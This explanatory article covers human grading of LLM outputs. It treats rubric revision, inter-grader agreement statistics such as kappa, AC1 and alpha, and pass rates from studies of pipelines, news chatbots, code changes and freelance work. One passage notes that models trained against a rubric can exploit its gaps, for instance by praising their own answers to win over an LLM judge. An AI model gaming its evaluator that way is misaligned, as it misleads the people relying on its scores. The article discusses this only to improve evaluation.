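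Comparisons were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A team checking whether a new prompt beats last year's would do better to have people grade both sets of outputs now than to compare a new pass rate with an old one.

### Getting criteria out of comments and comparisons

If people discover criteria by reading outputs, software might speed up the process. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn reviewers' inline comments into a rubric. The model then used the rubric to predict the comments, compared its predictions with the actual comments, and revised the rubric where they differed. Over ten rounds, a rubric for research proposals grew from five items to nine, including a new one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

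Another language model scored the predicted comments on documents set aside for testing. The average score was 2.90 out of 10 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 with the revised one. These averages overstate the benefit of a rubric, because in seven of the nine tasks the comments were synthetic and came from an existing rubric, so there was a rubric to recover. In the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, using a rubric raised scores much less, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays.

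Comparing outputs can reveal requirements that nobody thought to write down. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the computed numbers. A rubric that checks only the column's label and the sums gives both full marks, although only the formulas will update when someone edits the sheet. Anyone who sees the two attempts together will easily notice the difference.

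RubricCraft automates this comparison. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, its rubrics passed 29.5% of wrong outputs, against 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet. Its first drafts did about as well before any revision, so most of that improvement seems to come from how the system writes them, which can include consulting a reference solution. Comparing attempts from three different models did prompt revisions that a single attempt had not. AI reviewers checked 19 of these and judged 11 to be improvements, four neutral and four harmful. Some of the harmful revisions made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. People run the same risk when they adjust their criteria to fit a model's usual behaviour.

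*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) applied the idea to training, where a model is rewarded for meeting a rubric and can learn to exploit the rubric's gaps. For example, models are known to praise their own answers, which can lead an LLM judge to agree. A person writing a rubric beforehand is unlikely to anticipate this. The paper's system compares pairs of responses during training to find such behaviour, and it improved results by up to 8% over training with a fixed rubric.

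### Revising the rubric and regrading

A team can start grading without a perfect rubric. Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) note in *Revolt* that complete guidelines for crowdworkers are often prohibitively hard to write, even for seemingly simple concepts. It is more practical to treat the practice batch as a pilot round and revise the rubric as the graders go.

The pilot can end when new outputs stop prompting changes to the rubric. If 10% of outputs had some fault that the rubric did not cover, a random sample of 30 would miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Thirty outputs in a row that prompt no changes are therefore reasonable grounds for stopping, though they would probably miss a fault that affects one output in a hundred.

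Disagreements with an LLM judge can also expose vague wording. In the chatbot project described in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared the judge's scores with their own assessments, and the team used the mismatches to clarify its criteria and refine its scales. Because the judge's scores may sway the experts, this exercise belongs in the pilot, not the final grading.

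Each revision of the rubric should get a version number and a note of what changed, why, and which output prompted it. Writing such a note would have required the two participants to say whether "most" proper nouns was what the task required or merely what the model could manage. An overall mark is also worth keeping beside the separate criteria. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that breaking a judgment into parts fails to capture its full complexity and can distort grades. If an output meets every criterion but still seems bad to the grader, the rubric is probably missing a criterion.

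After a team revises its criteria, the earlier marks may be out of date. Shankar and colleagues suggest regrading, as teachers do when they adjust a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments. Graders don't always have to reread everything. Suppose a team had given the 84 medical summaries overall marks, with 57 good and 27 bad. If it adds or tightens a criterion, the bad summaries stay bad, so graders need to reread only the 57 good ones. If it relaxes a criterion, only the marks of the 27 bad ones can change. If it does both, graders need to reread all 84. This assumes that they applied the old rubric correctly.

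A program can do some of the regrading. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes relabelling items automatically wherever the new definition is precise enough, and sending only the ambiguous ones to people. For example, a script can apply a new word limit to every old output, but a person has to decide whether "a retired bus driver from Leeds" now counts as identifying information.

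For the final pass rate, the team should draw a fresh random set of outputs and grade it without changing the rubric. The pilot outputs shaped the criteria, and if the developer has been fixing the prompt at the same time, the pipeline may do unusually well on those inputs. If graders find a new kind of fault in the fresh set, they can finish with the same rubric and report separately how many outputs had the fault, since changing the rubric partway through would mix two standards in one pass rate.

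If grading continues for months, graders should also re-mark some old outputs among the new ones without being told which they are. A change in the marks for the old outputs shows how far the standard has moved. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeated items for this reason, but one per person is not enough. Their study repeated a single idea per person, and a researcher's score had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency. Chen and colleagues, who had far more data, estimated each month's shift from votes on other unchanged models. Subtracting that shift reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

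## Measuring agreement between graders

Regrading old outputs shows whether one person's standard has changed. A team also needs to know how much a mark depends on who gave it, so it has two or more people grade the same outputs separately and compares their marks. Researchers call this inter-annotator agreement, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes more than a dozen ways to calculate it. Six are enough for most pipelines, but they can give very different results for the same marks.

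### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose graders A and B each mark 100 outputs as good or bad. The table shows two invented batches. About 70% of outputs pass in the mixed batch, and 93% pass in the mostly good batch.

| | Mixed batch | Mostly good batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass the output | 60 | 88 |
| Both fail it | 20 | 2 |
| Only A passes it | 12 | 5 |
| Only B passes it | 8 | 5 |
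| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the two graders' marks match. It is easy to understand, and a team should always report it, but it depends heavily on how many judgments each comparison includes. Im's two graders gave identical answers to all three questions in only 48% of conversations, which is what one would expect if they agreed on each question about 78% of the time and their disagreements were independent.

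Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance. If two people each passed 93% of outputs at random, they would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or about 87%, of outputs. The 90% agreement in the mostly good batch is only 3 percentage points higher.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck when the same two people grade every output. If *P*ₒ is the raw agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

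κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The chance term, *P*ₑ, is calculated from each grader's pass rate. In the mixed batch, A passes 72 outputs and B passes 68. If their marks were unrelated, both would pass an output 0.72 × 0.68 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.28 × 0.32 = 9% of the time. *P*ₑ is the sum of these, 0.579 before rounding, so κ = (0.80 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579) = 0.52. In the mostly good batch, *P*ₑ is 0.870, so κ = (0.90 − 0.870) / (1 − 0.870) = 0.23.

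### When nearly everything passes

The graders agree more often in the mostly good batch, yet their kappa is less than half as high. Chance would produce 87% agreement there, so the graders can exceed it by at most 13 percentage points, and their ten disagreements remove most of that margin. In a batch where each grader passed half the outputs, ten disagreements would give a kappa of 0.80.

The low kappa is partly a quirk of the formula, but it can also reflect unreliable fail marks, even when the graders rarely make mistakes. Suppose each grader independently makes a mistake on 5% of outputs. The two will agree on 90.5% of outputs whatever the batch contains, but their kappa will be 0.81 if half the outputs are good and 0.45 if 95% are good. The graders are equally careful in both cases, but their fail marks are much less trustworthy in the second. When half the outputs are good, 95% of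 the outputs that a grader fails are really bad, compared with only 50% when 95% of the outputs are good.

Kappa can be interpreted in terms of how likely B is to fail an output that A failed. If both graders fail the same share *q* of outputs, this probability is *q* + κ(1 − *q*). For the mostly good batch, that is 0.07 + 0.232 × 0.93 = 0.286, or two of the seven outputs that A failed.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For pass/fail marks, where *p* is the average of the two graders' pass rates,

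*P*ₑ = 2*p*(1 − *p*).

This gives 0.42 for the mixed batch and 0.13 for the mostly good one, so the AC1 values are 0.66 and 0.89. AC1 is based on the idea that graders guess only on hard outputs, and that lopsided marks suggest few outputs were hard. As *p* approaches 1, the chance term approaches 1 for kappa and 0 for AC1.

James correctly describes AC1 as more stable than kappa when one answer dominates. But the two people who passed 93% of outputs at random would have an AC1 of about 0.85, so 0.89 is not much better than random grading.

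Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to summarise Reddit posts about harms from AI. Two researchers marked whether each of 100 summaries included the main harm in the post. They agreed on 93, with a kappa of 0.190 and an AC1 of 0.923. The paper describes its kappa values as "heavily deflated" by lopsided marks and concludes that the graders were consistently reliable.

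That conclusion is too generous. The three figures imply that both graders passed 92 summaries and both failed one. Of the other seven, one grader passed five and the other grader passed the remaining two. So of the eight summaries that at least one grader thought were missing the main harm, the graders agreed on only one. This hardly matters for estimating a pass rate, because one grader passed 97 summaries, the other passed 94, and they settled on 96 after discussion. But either grader's list of bad summaries would be an unreliable standard for testing an LLM judge.

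In the same study, two researchers also checked whether 100 Reddit posts described an AI harm, and about a third of the posts did. The researchers agreed slightly less often, on 90% of posts, but their kappa was 0.783.

If one grader passes everything and the other fails at least one item, kappa is zero, however often they agree. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, Young, Gabtraupov and colleagues (2026) had two people rate AI models for satellite imagery. On one yes-or-no question, the two agreed on 13 of 14 models, which gave a kappa of 0.00 and an AC1 of 0.923. If both had answered yes for all 14, kappa would have been undefined, because its formula would have required dividing zero by zero.

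The simplest remedy is to publish all four counts. Readers can then calculate whichever statistic they prefer and see how many of the bad outputs both graders caught.

### More graders and finer scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more graders. For an output that *a* graders pass and *b* graders fail, with *n* graders in total, the observed agreement is

*P*ᵢ = [*a*(*a* − 1) + *b*(*b* − 1)] / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

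Fleiss' kappa is based on the share of pairs of graders who agree on each output. With three graders marking pass or fail, a unanimous mark scores 1 and a two-to-one split scores 1/3. *P*ₒ is the average of these scores over all outputs. *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of all marks that are passes. Kappa is then (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), as in Cohen's kappa. Every output needs the same number of marks, but different people can grade different outputs.

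With two graders, Fleiss' kappa is the same as Scott's pi, an older statistic. It matches Cohen's kappa to two decimal places for the two invented batches, but the two statistics differ when one grader is much stricter than the other. Suppose A passes 90 of 100 outputs and B passes only 50, all of them among A's 90. They agree on 60 outputs. Cohen's kappa is 0.20 and Fleiss' is 0.05, because Cohen's calculates chance agreement from each grader's own pass rate, while Fleiss' uses the average of the two rates. Fleiss' kappa is better for a team that treats its graders as interchangeable, because that team should care whether their pass rates differ.

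Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. If *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, then

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Alpha is the most flexible of the six. It works with any number of graders and with missing marks, so it suits cases where each crowdworker has graded a different handful of outputs. It also works for scales. With squared differences, for example, a 4 against a 5 counts as a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. For two graders and pass/fail marks with none missing, alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. It pools the two graders' marks to calculate the chance term, unlike Cohen's kappa, with which James equates it. Alpha is 0.53 for the mixed batch and 0.24 for the mostly good one.

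The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between outputs:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance due to graders and error).

The intraclass correlation has several versions, and the choice can matter a lot. Suppose grader A gives three outputs scores of 2, 3 and 4, and grader B gives them 1, 2 and 3. The consistency version is a perfect 1, because A scores every output exactly one point higher than B. The absolute agreement version is 0.67. If the pass mark is 3, A passes two outputs and B passes one, so a team that turns scores into a pass rate should use absolute agreement. A separate version covers the common case in which different people grade different outputs.

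Scores that bunch together cause the same problem as lopsided pass/fail marks. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues had two people score, from 0 to 10, the evidence and explanations that three language models produced for fact-checked German claims. For the coherence of the explanations, the two graders' average scores for each claim differed by a mean of only 0.46 points, but alpha was −0.043. Across all six criteria, the mean difference was 0.84 points, alpha ranged from −0.043 to 0.419, and AC2, the version of AC1 for scales, ranged from 0.653 to 0.877.

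Hüsünbeyi and colleagues attribute the low alphas to bunched scores rather than large disagreement. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because two graders can score every output within half a point of each other and still not agree on which outputs are better, and ranking outputs depends on that agreement. The calculation may also have made the bunching worse. It used each grader's average over the three models, which removed any differences between the models that the scores were meant to reveal.

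### Averaging several graders

Individual graders can be quite unreliable even when their average is fairly dependable. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) report an example from search engine research, in which 46 paid contractors graded how well 2,268 documents answered search queries, on a scale from 0 to 4. At least three people graded each document. For single grades, alpha was 0.571 and the ICC was 0.572. Alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 when any one contractor was left out, so no single grader accounted for the low agreement.

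For the panels' average grades, the ICC was 0.802. This means that if a second panel of the same size graded the same documents, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.8. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the improvement. If single grades have reliability *r*, the average of *k* grades has reliability

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.572, the formula gives:

| Graders per output | Reliability of their average |
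|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.93 |

The second grader adds more information than the next three combined. Beyond about five graders, a team would probably learn more by spending the money on grading more outputs.

The formula can also estimate the reliability of a single grader from the reliability of an average. In Li and colleagues' study of grading scales, the averages of the grades given by 12 students were highly reliable, but they imply a reliability of only about 0.57 to 0.65 for a single student. A team with one grader should expect reliability closer to that range.

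A majority vote on pass/fail marks brings a similar gain. If three graders are each right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But independence is a big assumption. If all three misread a misleading rubric in the same way, the majority will be wrong too, and adding graders who make the same mistake won't help.

Teams should report the reliability of the labels they actually use. Suppose three people grade the same 50 outputs to measure agreement, and one of them then grades another 500 alone. The team should report the reliability of a single grader for those 500 labels, because the panel's reliability applies only to the 50 outputs that all three graded.

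### Agreement before and after discussion

All these statistics assume that the graders worked separately. If they talk first, agreement rises whether or not anyone has become a better grader. In the mixed batch, A and B disagreed on 20 outputs. If they discuss those outputs and come to agree on 15 of them, eight as good and seven as bad, raw agreement rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and kappa from 0.52 to 0.88. If they come to agree on all 20, kappa is 1. The discussion may have taught them something about the criteria, but the only way to find out is to have them grade a fresh batch separately.

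For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study of sycophancy in language models by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), three of the authors independently marked whether each of 299 responses agreed with the user when it should not have. They then discussed the conflicts and finalised their own labels, keeping their original view if they were not persuaded. Pairs of graders agreed on 90.91% to 96.99% of the final labels, with kappas from 0.814 to 0.939. The paper warns that these figures do not measure independent reliability. It gives none from before the discussion, so readers can't tell how much the graders changed their minds.

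All three graders gave a yes-or-no answer for 297 responses. They were unanimous on 269 but still split two to one on 28. Observed agreement, as calculated for Fleiss' kappa, is (269 + 28/3) / 297 = 93.7%, and kappa is about 0.87. The 28 split responses are probably the hardest cases and would be the obvious ones to reread when revising the rubric.

The published totals also show a pattern that kappa doesn't show. The first two graders disagreed on 27 of those 297 responses, and the first answered yes 27 more times than the second, so in every disagreement the first said yes and the second said no. All nine disagreements between the first and third graders also went in one direction, as did 19 of the 20 between the second and third. The graders had different thresholds for calling a response sycophantic and were not making random slips, and an hour or a day of discussion had not removed the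 difference.

Discussing a rule is less of a problem than discussing particular outputs. When Im's graders clarified the policy criterion and then separately regraded the conversations on it, their second set of marks was closer to independent, although they had already seen the conversations. Rowe and colleagues used the best order. They had the graders work alone, calculated agreement, and only then let the graders resolve their differences.

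Removing graders can also inflate agreement. In the study by Schmidt and colleagues, a separate team could exclude contractors who failed attention checks or agreed too little with the others. It excluded one of 47, which is unlikely to have changed the measured agreement much. If a team dropped a quarter of its graders for disagreeing, it would be measuring agreement among graders selected for agreeing.

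### How much agreement is enough?

Many papers describe their kappa with labels from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values from 0 to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". James reports a stricter convention for the ICC in medicine and psychology, where researchers often want at least 0.75 before they call reliability strong.

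These labels are convenient, but they don't mean much without context. On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement in the mostly good batch is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. James also cites researchers who argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks, and who would rather repeat the grading and compare the results. Another group James cites reviewed 591 language datasets and found that many papers report kappa without considering how lopsided the labels were, how many items there were or how much the graders knew.

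It makes more sense to judge agreement by what the marks are for. When a team wants a pass rate, disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. In the mixed batch, A and B disagree on 20 outputs and have a kappa of 0.52, but their pass rates are 72% and 68%. The first two graders in the sycophancy study had a kappa of 0.81, but one found sycophancy in 46% of responses and the other in 37%. A and B are the safer pair for a pass rate, despite their lower kappa. A team testing whether a check catches bad outputs should look at how often its graders fail the same ones.

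Any of these statistics needs a confidence interval, and the interval is often very wide. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of about 0.34 to 0.71 in the mixed batch and −0.09 to 0.56 in the mostly good one. The second interval is wider because kappa in that batch depends on so few outputs. If A and B had both failed just two of the ten outputs they split on, one that only A had failed and one that only B had failed, kappa would have doubled to 0.46. A *p*-value is a poor substitute because it only tests whether the graders agreed more than they would by chance, which people who have read the outputs should easily do.

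Schmidt and colleagues had 7,080 grades, and their interval for alpha was only 0.535 to 0.604. They calculated it by resampling whole queries, for the same reason that Im treated each task as the unit.

Few teams can collect thousands of double grades. If nearly everything passes, a team can get more failures to compare by giving the second grader extra outputs that look suspicious. Kappa then describes only that sample, because kappa depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. An estimate for the whole pipeline needs the same weighting as a pass rate from a targeted sample.

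### Reliability and validity

Agreement is evidence that marks are reliable, meaning that different graders give the same marks. Marks are valid if they measure what the team cares about, and reliable marks can easily be invalid. For example, if a rubric defined "concise" as at most 25 words, two graders would agree almost perfectly about every film note, but they would fail a 26-word note that any reader would call concise.

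The search study is a more realistic example. Schmidt and colleagues told their contractors to take each document at face value, and they state that the grades measure perceived relevance, not factual correctness. The panels' reliability of 0.80 is good for measuring perceived relevance, but it is not evidence that a highly graded document is true.

Graders can also agree for bad reasons. Those with similar training may share blind spots, and James notes that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing everyone towards superficial judgments. One EvalGen user marked outputs bad only for consistency, and two graders who both did this might agree closely on a rule that neither believed in.

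Graders may disagree because they were careless, because the output is ambiguous, or because they want different things from it, like the two developers who disagreed about whether #Nike should count as a company. The quickest way to find the cause is to read the outputs they disagreed on. If most of the disagreements are careless mistakes, a second or third grader will help. If they come from a vague criterion, the team should rewrite it and grade a new batch. If the graders understand the criterion and still want different things, more grading won't settle the question, and whoever is responsible for the pipeline has to decide.

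## Pass rates that human graders have found

In five studies published since 2024, human graders accepted between 0.8% and 79% of an AI system's work. Only one study graded LLM pipelines in the strict sense, with a fixed prompt run over many inputs. The others graded software changes, chatbots' answers to news questions, and professional work such as animations and reports. In all five, people judged whether an output met a request well enough, but their standards differed widely.

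### Nine pipelines from LangChain users

To test SPADE, Shankar and colleagues assembled nine pipelines from LangChain users, with about 75 graded outputs for each. An output was good if it followed the prompt's instructions. The pass rates here are calculated from the paper's counts of good and bad outputs.

| Pipeline | Prompt versions | Good | Bad | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code reviews | 8 | 60 | 16 | 79% |
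| Negotiation strategies | 8 | 27 | 19 | 59% |
| Outfit ideas | 16 | 48 | 34 | 59% |
| Statistics discussions | 3 | 39 | 31 | 56% |
| Lecture summaries | 14 | 27 | 22 | 55% |
| Earnings call summaries | 5 | 48 | 52 | 48% |
| Twitter threads | 4 | 50 | 56 | 47% |
| Onboarding emails | 3 | 43 | 55 | 44% |
| Workout routines | 3 | 19 | 31 | 38% |
| All nine | | 361 | 316 | 53% |

The pooled pass rate of 53% is close to the 51% for product descriptions and below the 68% for medical summaries. The Wilson interval runs from 26% to 52% for workout routines and from 69% to 87% for code reviews, so their pass rates almost certainly differ. Most of the other pipelines' rates are too close together to rank on samples of this size.

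Pipelines with longer edit histories had higher pass rates. Graders passed 64% of the outputs from the four pipelines with at least eight prompt versions, and 47% of the outputs from the five with three to five versions. This difference would be expected if developers fix faults as they revise, but it could also be a coincidence, because there are only nine pipelines and each has a different task. Most of the histories are also incomplete, because they include only the versions that developers chose to publish.

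A low pass rate can come mostly from one fault. In the email pipeline, a single automatic check failed all 55 bad emails and none of the 43 good ones. Shankar and colleagues suggest that most of the bad emails lacked an encouragement to contact the company. If so, adding one sentence might have raised the pass rate far above 44%.

The main weakness of these figures is the inputs. ChatGPT invented the inputs for six of the nine pipelines, such as pull requests (proposed code changes) in a range of programming languages, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand. Invented inputs may be tidier than real ones, which would make the pass rates too high, or more varied, which could make them too low. Two other pipelines used public datasets of earnings calls and talks. Only the outfit pipeline had examples from a working product, and a developer at the startup supplied both the outputs and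 the marks. If the developer picked examples to show a range of good and bad results, the 59% is a poor estimate of the pass rate for what customers saw. Leaving that pipeline out barely changes the pooled rate.

### News answers from four chatbots

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

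A team of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions and another 353 to questions of local interest. They did not know which chatbot had written each answer. They rated its accuracy, quotations, sources and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it falsely attributed opinions to the broadcaster. For each criterion they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

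Of the answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The same marks therefore give a pass rate of 55% if only significant issues count as failures, and 19% if any issue does.

Some of the faults were plain errors. In one example from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle named Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the source it cited had the correct information. Other faults were subtler. ChatGPT's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE described a French politician as lacking "experience", but the source had suggested a lack of "preparation". The RTVE journalist considered this a very relevant nuance, though many readers would have accepted the wording.

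Problems with sources were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy (including quotations) and 14% for context. They also explain most of the difference between the chatbots:

| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
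| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

The last column comes from the counts in the report's appendix and leaves out errors in quotations, where Gemini did worst. Gemini has by far the worst overall result, and without it the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%. Yet it had the fewest significant factual inaccuracies. A sourcing failure could mean that an answer gave no direct source, which matters a lot to a broadcaster but much less to someone who only wants to know how many countries are hosting the World Cup.

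The project teams reviewed every significant issue to confirm that the evidence supported it. This should have removed many false alarms, but the methodology describes no search for significant issues that the journalists had missed, and no second round of independent grading. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in the outcome. The report argues for regulation of AI companies and for more control over how chatbots use broadcasters' work. Hiding the chatbots' names prevented the journalists from favouring one chatbot over another, but they could still have been influenced by how a chatbot had treated their employer's reporting.

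The BBC had run an earlier round alone, published in February 2025. Between that round and the BBC's part of the new study, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Some of that improvement may have come from asking fewer questions about developing stories, which chatbots are known to handle badly. There were fewer of these because coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance.

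There seems to have been no repeat in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a news report from July, still gives the October 2025 figures. The closest work is a separate British project, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, for which fact checkers graded several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They found reliable answers to many of the questions, but some answers presented outdated information as current, and others gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The questions and criteria were different, so the results can't show whether the 45% has fallen.

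### Code changes and the human baseline

If journalists find significant faults in 45% of answers, the answers may be poor or the journalists may be strict. One way to tell is to have them also grade human work, without telling them which is which. The broadcasters did not do this, but METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used this method for software in a study published in March 2026.

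METR started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported to open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it fixes the problem. In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a change into the project's code. METR wanted to know how often maintainers would merge changes that had passed the tests.

Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. These changes covered 95 problems, and all but 31 had passed the tests. They were mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers were not told where any change came from.

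The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. All of them had once been good enough to accept, so on this evidence a maintainer's rejection is far from proof that a change is bad. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to something they would merge, so many of the rejections seem to have been over details.

METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by the human one:

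adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68.

If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%. The human changes all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment. On average, the models' test scores were 34.9 percentage points above their raw acceptance rates and 24.2 points above their adjusted rates.

These two gaps give the approximate averages. The adjustment divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47% and narrows the gap by 10.7 points. The raw acceptance rate must therefore be about 23%, the adjusted rate about 33%, and the average test score about 58%. The maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the changes that passed the tests, compared with two in three of the human changes.

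The adjustment is sensible but rough. The Wilson interval for 32 acceptances out of 47 runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap between tests and maintainers would be about 15 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 points with a baseline of 80%. The gap is substantial either way, but the figure of 24.2 points is less precise than it looks.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. Suppose they accept 10% of bad changes. If *p* is the true share of good AI changes, then 0.68*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.23, which gives *p* = 22%, not 33%. METR had no set of human changes known to be bad, so it could not estimate how often the maintainers accept bad changes.

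Maintainers rejected changes mainly because they did not solve the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The later Claude Opus 4 was accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were purely about quality. GPT-5 did markedly worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

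A change with poor style can still fix the bug, so METR tried a lower threshold, counting a change as good if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that threshold. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores, so maintainers' strictness about the last few details can't explain the whole gap.

METR favoured the AI in some ways, by removing leftover debugging files from the AI's changes and telling the maintainers not to insist on new tests. Other features of the study worked against the AI, such as giving each agent only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. METR states that it has not found a limit on what the models can do. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic tools, and they may have recognised some of the old human changes, which would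 have made the baseline too high. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more than a year old by December 2026.

### Freelance projects and professional tasks

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had graders compare AI agents' work with that of human freelancers. The team bought past work from freelancers, including the client's brief, the accompanying files and the finished product, and assembled 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agents received the same briefs and files as the freelancers.

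Three people graded each piece of work, and the majority decided the result. Each grader marked the work as worse than the freelancer's and not acceptable to "a reasonable client", as good as the freelancer's and acceptable, or better than the freelancer's, and gave written reasons. The automation rate is the share of projects marked as good as the freelancer's or better. A grader could take up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average.

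Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project but gave it up because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Sadler saw the same problem in breaking a judgment into parts. An overall mark avoids it, but the graders' comments then have to supply the reasons for failure. Across roughly 400 evaluations, 46% of the AI work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete, 18% had corrupted files and 15% was inconsistent (for example, a house might look different from one view to the next). Some work had more than one fault. A common failure was a video that lasted eight seconds when the brief asked for eight minutes.

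The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. The worst of the six main agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 0.8%, or about two. A difference of four projects is too small to rank the six agents, so Mazeika and colleagues also had graders compare the agents' work in pairs.

The paper reports that graders agreed 94.4% of the time and calls this high reliability. Such agreement is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every project fails, because two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. Better evidence comes from an audit in which the researchers rechecked all the work marked as successful for mistaken passes. With so few passes, a handful of these mistakes could have doubled the score.

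Scores rose quickly in 2026. Human evaluators still judged every piece of work in that year's update, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports scores of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That score is comparable with the 2.5% if people also graded Claude Fable 5.2's work, as the index's method requires.

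Grading is harder at these pass rates. Mazeika and colleagues expected graders to agree less as the work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and giving them more time. A new agreement figure would also be more informative than the old one, because graders would now agree by chance only about 50% of the time.

GDPval, which appeared in the same month as the Remote Labor Index, used a similar standard but produced a very different result. In blind comparisons, experts judged the best model's work at least as good as a human professional's just under half the time. Mazeika and colleagues accept that models were near human parity on GDPval's tasks, which they describe as work common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration. The Remote Labor Index's projects include far more design, audio and video, and took people more than twice as long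 as the tasks in earlier comparable benchmarks.

Newer GDPval scores may not come from human graders. In GDPval-AA, one widely used version, a language model makes the comparisons. METR suspects that its warning about reading too much into benchmark scores also applies to GDPval-AA.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

| Study | Work graded | Graders | Standard for a pass | Share passed | Date of the AI systems |
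|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 677 outputs of nine pipelines | The researchers, and one developer | Meets the prompt's instructions | 53% (38% to 79% by pipeline) | 2024 or earlier |
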